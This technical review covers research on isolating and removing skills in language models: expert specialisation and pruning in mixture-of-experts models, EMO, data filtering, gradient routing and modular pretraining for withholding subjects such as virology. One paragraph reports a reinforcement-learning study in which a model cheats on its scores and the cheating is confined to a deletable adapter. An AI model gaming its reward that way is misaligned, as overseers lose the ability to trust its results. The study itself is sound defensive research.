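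Mixture-of-experts models are less modular than they look. The experts share the same attention heads and residual stream. A single token uses few experts, but a program of a thousand tokens may use nearly all of them. As in ordinary training, nothing rewards the model for dividing the work by subject. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, found that the original architecture, which is decades old, could fail to divide even MNIST digits among its experts in an intuitive way.

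### What the experts specialise in

Early studies of large models disagreed about whether experts specialise by domain. Mixtral, a 2024 model with eight experts per layer, seemed to route tokens mainly by syntax. OLMoE, an open model from the same year with 64 smaller experts per layer, used noticeably different experts for text from different domains, though later researchers have cited its analysis as evidence for both sides. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that Mixtral's experts specialised so little because of "sparse upcycling", which starts the experts as copies of a block from an ordinary model.

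Their own explanation of specialisation starts from the fact that the router is only a matrix. For two tokens with activations x and y,

|Rx − Ry| ≤ ‖R‖ · |x − y|

where ‖R‖ is the most that R can stretch any direction. Tokens with similar activations therefore get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. The reverse doesn't hold, because R can ignore some of the differences between two tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. On this account, experts specialise in regions of the activation space, and they match human subjects only as far as those regions do.

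The regions match at a coarse level, since mathematical texts and ordinary web pages have different average activations and use different experts. They don't match well at a finer level. The researchers took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions and compared the experts that handled most of the tokens in each solution. These experts overlapped by about 60% when different models answered the same question, which was no more than when one model answered different questions. The model that wrote a solution evidently mattered about as much as the question. All the texts were mathematical, though, so this is little evidence about whether mathematics as a whole has its own experts.

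Routing can also change between reading a prompt and writing an answer. In the last layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but it did much more damage once the text included the model's answers. Choosing which experts to keep by running a model on prompts alone could therefore remove some that it needs for answering.

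In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeekMoE relies mostly on a few experts whatever the subject. This older model uses 6 of its 64 routed experts for each token. Very few experts handled over half of the routing decisions, and using only the top expert instead of all six raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 5%. The layer's activations were also nearly the same with one expert as with six (cosine similarity of up to 0.95). This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both versions included the same residual stream, which would make them similar even if the experts' outputs differed.

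*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a group a "standing committee". In three models, committees of two to five experts per layer received up to 70% of the routing weight across nine groups of school and university subjects. Suppressing the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. But the researchers did not compare this with suppressing other experts, so the damage might not be specific to the committee. They also normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and that token may be similar in biology and law questions.

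Some experts specialise in something narrower than a subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to label hundreds of experts and found specialists in operations such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They also found that single neurons in experts detected individual concepts better than single neurons in ordinary models did. This comparison somewhat favours the experts, because they picked the best result from every expert in every layer and tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already selected for it.

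Examining the neurons inside experts helps reconcile these findings. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every neuron in six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weighting. They selected the top-scoring 6.25% for each of nine kinds of text, such as code, Chinese and medical questions. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%.

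Many of the top neurons for one kind of text were not top neurons for any other. Most of these specialized neurons were in experts that held more than their expected share of them, and the router tended to send that kind of text to those experts. But the same experts also held neurons for other kinds of text. An expert can therefore hold more than its share of medical neurons without being a purely medical module, and deleting it would partly remove several skills. Zhou and colleagues instead prune individual neurons across all the experts.

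### Deleting experts to keep one skill

Mixed experts might still be separable enough to prune. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, tried this on DeepSeek-R1 with a method called EASY-EP. They ran the model on 25 examples from a domain, including its own answers, and gave each expert the score

Σ pᵢ · |Eᵢ(x)| · (1 − cos(x, x′)), summed over the tokens that used it

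where x′ is the token's activations after the layer has added the experts' output. An expert scores highly if the router gives it a large weight, its output is large, and it works on tokens that the experts change a great deal.

Dong and colleagues kept the best 128 of the 256 experts in each layer, choosing them separately for each domain, and the average score on eight benchmarks fell only from 67.2 to 66.6. When they kept 128 at random, it fell to 17.4. Random pruning had worked far better in Michaud and colleagues' Python model, but they retrained that model after pruning it, and Dong and colleagues did not retrain theirs.

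They also tested whether some experts serve only one domain by deleting those that ranked in the top 128 for one domain but not for the other two. Without the science experts, the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 70.9 to 59.1, while the competition mathematics score did not fall. Deleting the mathematics experts reduced the mathematics score from 77.1 to 67.3 and barely affected science or coding. This is good evidence that some experts are specialised, but the model kept most of each skill without them.

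The pruned models also kept a good deal of what they were not meant to keep. Each row below shows a version of DeepSeek-R1 with half its experts:

| Experts chosen for | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts kept | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 |

Without retraining, the pruned science model could still solve most of the mathematics problems and more than half of the coding problems, so it would not suit anyone who needed those skills removed. Dong and colleagues suggest that the pruned models kept core reasoning experts that many domains use.

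Later methods better preserve the chosen skill. *OMP-MoE* (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model, which then scored 89.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 89.1% for the full model. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) chooses the set of experts that together best reproduce the layer's original output, instead of scoring each expert separately. It reports gains of up to 16 points over earlier methods, especially after large cuts.

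Part of this success may come from redundancy. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) found that about half the experts in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models could be removed without loss, and that the pattern was similar across subjects. If the remaining half can do everything, its success at coding does not show that coding is separate from its other abilities. However, *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) argues that using general text to choose which experts to keep tends to preserve generalists and discard specialists that matter in only one domain, so each new domain needs a new round of pruning.

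### Why the specialists are not enough

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) tested whether the experts most specific to coding could write code, using Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. One method kept the experts with the highest ratio of importance on code to importance on general text. With half its experts left, the Qwen model solved 20% of the problems in a Python test, compared with 89% for the full model. It solved 90% when another method kept the experts that contributed most, on average, to examples that were mostly code.

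The ratio fails because it is near 1 for any expert that matters equally for code and conversation, however much the model depends on that expert. These experts seem to handle syntax, formatting and other work that every input needs. This shared work is the common core again, and here it is large enough that a model made mainly of specialists barely works.

With the better method, the loss on general conversation rose from 1.65 to 2.49 nats, as intended, while the loss on code rose by only 0.02. But the method did not transfer to the Gemma model, where it reduced the coding score by 16.5 points and a simpler method based on the router's probabilities did best. Even the successful Qwen version lost 4.5 points on a second, broader Python test. Jha also found that loss can be a misleading measure of a pruned model's performance. A Qwen model with a random half of its experts had a lower loss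 on code than the full model, yet it solved only 31% of the problems because its answers collapsed into repetition. This is a reason to be cautious about Michaud and colleagues' Python models, which they compared by loss alone.

After a deeper cut that left a quarter of its experts, the Qwen model scored 79% on coding. Jha then trained it on 1,863 of the full model's answers, without changing the remaining experts. This raised the score to 84% and reversed about two thirds of the increase in loss on general conversation. Some of the recovery on general conversation is unsurprising, since roughly 30% of the prompts were general, but the training took under three hours on one small machine.

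Experiments that boost experts provide weaker evidence about separation than experiments that delete them. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tripled the router's weight for a single "mathematics expert" in each of ten models, and all ten improved on mathematics questions. Each expert was evidently useful, but the models may also have needed many others.

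### EMO and the document pool

A standard model still performs well when pruned to about half its experts, but much less well below that. DeepSeek-R1's average score fell to 45.2 with a quarter of its experts left, although the related DeepSeek-V3 declined less. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) instead changed the training so that small groups of experts would learn to work by themselves.

Their method relies on the fact that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject. During training, EMO chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in that document has to use experts from the pool. The pool D contains the d experts with the highest average probability over the document's T tokens:

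D = top d experts by (1/T) Σ pₜ

For each token, the router then ignores the experts outside the pool and rescales the rest:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ pₜ(j), summed over the experts j in D

and the token uses the k experts with the highest p̂ₜ. Suppose a token's probabilities for four experts are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the document's pool contains only the first and third. The new probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33. The second expert would have been this token's second choice, but the rest of the document did not favour it enough.

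Different documents can have different pools, and nobody has to label the documents. If two medical articles have similar activations, the router will tend to give them similar pools, so those experts will be trained together on medical text. A small pool size d makes the groups tighter but leaves fewer experts available for each document. If d equals the total number of routed experts, the model is an ordinary mixture of experts.

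Training with a fixed pool size lowered accuracy, mainly when the model was then used with a different number of experts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, a model trained with pools of 32 scored 36.6% with 32 experts, 33.6% with all 128 and 29.6% with 8. The researchers then drew the pool size d at random for each document, from k up to the number of routed experts. This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts, 38.1% with all 128 and 33.7% with 8.

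Load balancing also had to change. Developers usually calculate the balancing term separately on each group of chips, which may hold only a few documents at a time. The term then rewards the router for spreading those few documents over all the experts, while the pool restricts each document to some of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that this conflict made training unstable, so they counted the tokens sent to each expert across all the groups instead. One document could then use medical experts and another legal ones, as long as each expert received roughly the same number of tokens overall.

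Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest a related reason why small batches prevent specialisation even in standard models. In a simplified setting, they proved that load balancing trains the router to ignore whatever all the tokens in a batch have in common. If a batch contains only a few texts, they may share a subject, which the router would then learn to ignore.

### How well the small groups work

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token uses eight. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion with a declining step size. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data.

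The paper describes the full models as equal, which is roughly right, although EMO did slightly worse on four of the five sets of tests. It scored 57.9 against 59.7 on tasks that require written answers, and 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics problems. On MMLU it did slightly better, with 42.8% against 42.4%.

EMO and the standard model differ much more after experts are deleted. For each of 16 subject areas in MMLU, the researchers ranked the experts by their average routing probability on examples from that area and kept the top ones. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average and the standard model about 10. With an eighth, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. MMLU questions have four options, and these models are weak enough that a 15-point loss would leave the standard model close to chance, while EMO would keep most of its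 advantage over guessing. A single prompt with a few worked examples was often enough to identify which experts to keep. Choosing the experts with EASY-EP did not prevent the standard model's large losses.

Comparing a group of experts from EMO with a model built at the smaller size is a harder test. In shorter training runs of 130 billion tokens, 32-expert groups matched or beat a standard model trained with only 32 experts. Eight-expert groups also matched or beat an ordinary dense model of similar size, and scored nearly twice as high on school mathematics. So the small groups benefited from being trained as part of a larger model, which is the advantage Michaud and colleagues hoped extraction would have.

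On the miscellaneous questions that MMLU classes as "other", however, the groups did worse than the models trained at the smaller size. Wang, Bhagia and Min left this category out of their averages. They see the failure as evidence that EMO's skills are in different groups, since such varied questions need too many of the groups. This is plausible, and it also means that the method suits only tasks with a recognisable subject.

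They also grouped tokens by how the router assigned them to experts. In the standard model, the groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, they were topics such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. EMO's training forces tokens from the same document to share experts, which explains some of the grouping by topic. But it doesn't force separate articles about health to use the same experts. Broad subjects were also easier to tell apart by their routing in EMO than in the standard model.

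Finally, the researchers tried to add this structure to a finished model. They took the standard model after its 1 trillion tokens and used document pools only for the last 50 billion. The MMLU scores, in percent, were:

| Experts kept | EMO | Pools added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The late version was worse at every size, but with 32 experts it lost only 3.5 points, about a third as much as the standard model. That may be the more useful result for developers who already have a large model, because it took only about 5% of the training.

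### What a group of experts leaves out

Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, or restrict access to biomedical ones, but they did not test this. They report how well each group of experts does on its own subject, but not whether the biology group lacks knowledge of law, or whether a model without the biology group can still answer biology questions. The results from DeepSeek-R1 show that these questions can have very different answers, although EMO's groups may well be more cleanly separated by subject.

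The random pool size is one reason for doubt. The average pool contains slightly more than half of the routed experts, so many biology documents could train experts far outside the core biology group. The shared expert and the attention heads also learn from every document. A convincing test would be to delete the biology group, retrain the remaining model briefly on a little biology, and compare the result with a model that had never been trained on any.

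Earlier attempts to train modular mixtures had less success or needed more supervision. Training for ModuleFormer (2023) rewarded a strong statistical link between tokens and experts, but its developers compared it only with dense models. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce it, their version did no better than a standard mixture and got much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts.

Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025) divide the training data into preset domains, train separate experts on them and merge the experts into one model. The experts can then work separately, but developers have to decide what the domains are and label the data. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that such labels are often ambiguous and build in human assumptions, and that fixed domains adapt poorly to new uses. They also argue that dividing the data this way limits overall performance, though they did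 not compare EMO with either system.

The objections to preset domains are strongest when the aim is to save memory. Preset domains have an advantage for removing a skill, because the developers at least know which texts trained each expert. In EMO, they have to infer from the routing which experts learned a subject.

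## Sending each kind of data to its own parameters

Developers who know which texts teach a skill can decide before training where the network will store it. They reserve some of the parameters for that skill, let the labelled texts change only those parameters, and delete them after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. It requires labelled data, but nobody has to search the finished network for the right neurons.

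### Choosing what an example may change

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a number that depends on the example's label. In its simplest form, the usual update becomes

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

where m is 1 if this kind of example may change the weight w, and 0 if it may not. The whole network still helps to predict the next token. The reserved part can therefore rely on the rest of the network for ordinary English, and only has to learn what the rest doesn't know.

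Cloud and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. Their network compressed each picture into 32 numbers and then redrew the picture from them. During training, the digits 0 to 4 could shape only the first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A penalty on the size of the numbers discouraged the network from using both halves for every digit. They then trained a new network to redraw all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it drew almost the same picture every time. Leaving 0 to 4 out of the training data would probably not have produced this failure, because an ordinary network trained on only one of these sets of digits can also redraw the other fairly well.

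Gradient Routing applied a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate to a small language model. The procedure added extra neurons to the model, trained it on children's stories and then deleted the extra neurons. The aim was to make the model bad at stories that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland, which made up one in five. During training, the original neurons in certain layers learned more slowly than usual, or not at all, from selected tokens in those stories. After the deletion, a few steps of training on the other stories repaired the damage it had caused.

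### Leaving the data out

If developers can label the unwanted texts, they could leave those texts out of the training data. This approach, data filtering, is the benchmark for removing knowledge because a model can't contain knowledge it had no chance to learn.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical tokens. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering did less harm to knowledge of biology. Both methods were more effective in larger models. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document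 filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Filtering produces only one model per training run, so a supplier who wants versions with and without virology has to train twice. It also depends on finding nearly all the relevant text, because models can learn from small amounts of it. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A filter strict enough to catch everything also removes a lot of harmless text. One classifier for hazardous biology found 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not hazardous.

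### How unlabelled examples end up in the reserved part

Gradient routing works better than filtering when labels are missing. In the forest experiment, it removed more whenever some forest stories were unlabelled, and the advantage remained after brief retraining on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

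Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples first builds useful features in the reserved part. Those features are also active on similar unlabelled examples, where they already reduce the error, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing.

Some simple algebra shows how this could work. Suppose the right answer on forest stories is t, and the network's answer is c + f, where c comes from the core and f from the reserved part. Both start at zero, and half the stories have labels. The error t − c − f pushes equally on c and f, but labelled stories change only f, while unlabelled stories change both. So f moves twice as far as c, and training stops when

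f = 2t/3 and c = t/3

Deleting the reserved part leaves a third of the answer. With filtering, the core would train only on the unlabelled stories until c = t. Filtering would therefore remove none of the answer. In a real network, the reserved part's early lead might also compound, as it did for the attention heads in Nguyen and colleagues' theorem.

Absorption works only if the reserved part is running when the model trains on an unlabelled example. DEMix, a 2021 design, gives each domain its own expert in every layer and runs only the expert that matches the label. When it was trained on stories, unlabelled forest stories went to the expert for other stories, which learned about forests from them. Deleting the forest expert therefore removed none of the model's knowledge of forests unless every forest story had a label.

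Labels that cover only part of a subject can also be enough. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. The evidence for separation is that, after 32 steps of repair on web pages and some retraining on two biology texts, the loss on biology was still 0.18 above its original level, while the loss on web pages was only 0.03 above. The gap was almost as large when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

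### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. The original version blocked the error signal as it passed backwards through certain neurons, which also disturbed the learning of everything before them. It still let labelled texts change some of the shared weights. The new version calculates all the changes normally and then cancels those to the weights outside the reserved part. It treats three kinds of text differently:

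| Text | Reserved part during prediction | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Reserved part only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | All |
| Confidently labelled as other subjects | Off | Everything except the reserved part |

The last row prepares the model for the deletion, since it regularly has to manage without the reserved part during training.

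The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so they contained realistic mistakes. Biology also appears in articles about other subjects, so the researchers compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

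To compare losses on different subjects, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally badly. These are the reductions:

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Selective masking removed the most biology knowledge while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It also reduced general knowledge by an amount equivalent to about 6% of the training computation (the paper gives both 5% and 6%). The filtered models gained general knowledge because they were trained on other material in place of the removed biology.

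Shilov and colleagues also measured how much of an unwanted skill leaked into the rest of the network when some of its data was unlabelled. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill, and left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters set aside for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

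They then looked for absorption directly by measuring how much each text would change each part of the network without masking. Spanish text changed the reserved part much more than English text did, but both changed the other weights by similar amounts. Absorption therefore can't be the whole explanation unless the direction of those changes also matters, which the researchers suspect it does.

### Why unlearning afterwards is easier to undo

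The usual alternative to both methods is unlearning, which trains a finished model to do badly at a subject. To compare the methods, Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model with its knowledge of biology intact. A model treated with RMU, which unlearns a subject by scrambling the model's internal representation of it, needed 13 million tokens of biology. The models trained with selective masking and with the strict filter each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million.

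Part of this resistance could come from the masked model being slightly worse at everything. The researchers also compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology had been only superficially removed.

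RMU probably does so much worse because it leaves most of the relevant weights in place, whereas gradient routing removes them. In this experiment, RMU changed only the neuron weights in three of the model's 16 layers. The other 13 layers, and all the attention heads, still held whatever they had learned about biology, so retraining mainly had to repair the connection to it.

Unlearning is imprecise for the same reasons as pruning. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, tried to make a model forget individual Wikipedia articles. Two standard unlearning methods damaged facts from similar articles about as quickly as facts that appeared only in the target article.

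### One core and several modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a few small modules beside the neurons in every layer of a transformer, one for each subject that a supplier may want to withhold. The output of a layer's neurons is then

core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

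where each switch m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router, because the label of the text decides which module runs during training and the supplier decides afterwards.

A virology text activates the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core only with a probability that the researchers set. General text always updates the core, and sometimes a randomly chosen module runs alongside it, so that the core learns to work with or without a module.

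The researchers measured the result with a compute ratio:

(training steps after which an ordinary model reaches the same loss) / (all the ordinary model's training steps)

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that an ordinary model needed 60% of its training to predict virology texts as well as the model being tested. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the tested model keeps and as low as possible for those it loses.

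In a small test, the modules held four topics from a collection of children's stories, and the core learned the other 44. The last column shows the removed topics after retraining on 128 short passages from each:

| Method | Core stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
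| Core model with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came very close to five separately trained models. DEMix did badly at everything because it has no shared core, so each expert had to learn the language from its own small share of the stories. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, since most of what helps predict one children's story also helps predict another. Given an opening about a strange whirring sound outside a farmhouse, the model continued with a small glowing alien when it had its module for alien encounters, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it didn't.

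The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, and the core had 16 billion. GRAM again did about as well as separate filtered models on both the kept and the removed subjects, with a fifth of the training. It also resisted retraining much better than MaxEnt, though the test represented an attacker with few resources, who used only about half a million tokens per subject.

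A simpler method is to train a core model on filtered data, freeze it, and then train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each subject. With complete labels, this did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment. Developers therefore don't need gradient routing to make skills removable if they can label all the data and add the skills at the end. GRAM worked better when several subjects were on together, because turning on all the adapters at once made the model worse. Four modules that work in any combination give 16 different models from one training run.

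When labelled text is more likely to change the core, the model gets better at that text's subject, but more of the subject remains after deletion. In the children's stories, raising this probability from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratio on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04. The ratio on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, and reached 0.97 after retraining.

### With half the labels missing

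Roland and colleagues then compared the methods in 400-million-parameter models with half the labels removed. In GRAM, unlabelled text ran through the core and every module and could update all of them. Filtering and adapters had to treat it as general text. With all four subjects removed, GRAM's average compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

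This result is the best evidence for using gradient routing instead of a filter, because real labels are always incomplete. But the researchers had to change the sizes of the core and modules to get good results, and they hid half of the labels regardless of the texts' content. A real classifier might consistently miss one kind of virology text, such as laboratory protocols. The module would then absorb those texts only if they resembled the labeled ones.

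Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores and may find ways to cheat. They sent examples of cheating that a monitor detected to a removable adapter. Deleting the adapter reduced all cheating to almost zero in an 8-billion-parameter model, though performance on the real task sometimes fell. They found only weak evidence that absorption explained the reduction.

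### Results at larger sizes

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each with its virology module on and the other three off. Filtering removed more from larger models, and GRAM removed a similar amount. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn facts and terms specific to a subject, which a filtered model misses.

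The 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep. The researchers traced this to a change in training. To save memory, they added up the changes from several small batches of text before applying them. In the smaller models, this mixed changes from general text into those meant for the modules, which weakened what the modules learned. The researchers had compensated by training those models on three or four times as much text from each special subject. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the mixing but kept the extra text. This explanation is supported by a test at 200 million parameters, in which fixing the mixing raised the ratio on the kept subject from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratios on the removed subjects. The jump is therefore not evidence that the method suddenly improves with size.

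The trend in removal is more trustworthy, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. DeepSeek-R1 has more than 130 times as many parameters as the largest of these models.

### Six million removable articles

GRAM needs a module for every subject, which would be impractical if a publisher could ask to withdraw any one of a million articles. Ghosal and colleagues instead gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own combination of neurons. Every layer of their model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 of those 8,000 the model uses for it.

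Facts found in only one article tend to collect in that article's 100 neurons. Those neurons are trained on far less unrelated text than the shared ones, so they learn the fact sooner and leave the shared neurons little to learn about it. When the researchers switched to the neurons of the most similar other article, the model mostly lost the facts unique to the first article and kept those that also appeared in others. It then closely matched a model trained without the first article.

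In pruning terms, these articles are badly entangled, since about 75,000 of them share each neuron in the pool. They are still separable because any two articles share, on average, only about one of their 100 neurons. Permanently deleting one article's neurons should therefore do little harm to any other article, but the damage would add up over many deletions. Keeping the neurons but never selecting that article's set avoids this damage, but anyone who has the weights can select the set again.

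### What stays behind

All of these methods require someone to name the unwanted skill, or at least the source, before training starts. Training a large model can take months, and its developers may not know which skills will worry them by the end. If they miss one, they can only train again or fall back on unlearning. EMO needs no labels, but it doesn't guarantee what each group of experts learns.

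Dangerous knowledge is harder to isolate when it overlaps with ordinary knowledge. Cloud and colleagues note that ordinary biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Routing only the weapons texts leaves that knowledge in the core, while routing all of biology takes it away from people with good reasons to use it. They argue that gradient routing could offer a better compromise than filtering, but they don't claim that it removes the need for one. A person could also supply the missing facts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to this.

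It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training changes the core, and Roland and colleagues point out that it could strengthen or weaken the separation. Some evidence from filtering is reassuring, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models still gave poor medical answers after chat training and learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. But a filtered model has no module to delete, so these results don't cover what happens when a supplier removes a module after chat training.

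Almost all the evidence from routing also consists of losses on text. Loss can be misleading, as it was for Jha's pruned models, so a model's loss on virology text may poorly predict what it could help someone do in a laboratory.

### From removing a skill to keeping only one

A general model remains general after a narrow subject is removed from it. In GRAM's main experiment, each module has about 49 million parameters, and the rest of the network, the core, has about 800 million. A version with the core and only the virology module would keep roughly 85% of all the parameters, along with everything the core had learned about history, cooking and Python.

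The virology module can't serve as a small virology model either, because it learned to correct the core's answers. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, masking had confined biology to so few weights that even the complete network, before the deletion, did no better on biology than an ordinary model with 15% of the computation. Looser masking raised this to 70%, and after the deletion the model still did about as badly on biology as an ordinary model with 12% of the computation.

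In principle, developers could give every subject its own module and keep only what all the subjects need in the core. Roland and colleagues moved partway towards this by raising the number of removable story topics from 4 to 20. Performance on the kept topics stayed close to the ordinary model's, but 80% of the training text still went to the core. The failure of DEMix suggests that a core has to be fairly large when each subject has little text of its own.

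Gradient routing does not make the core itself modular. The core's neurons learn from all the general text together, so pruning it for one skill would be as difficult as in any other network. Routing could still make that pruning safer. Michaud and colleagues' recovery training sometimes brought back the unwanted task along with the wanted one, but it would be much less likely to restore a subject that the core had hardly learned. A developer could use modules to remove the few skills that must be gone and then prune the core only to make the model smaller, though Roland and colleagues did not try this.
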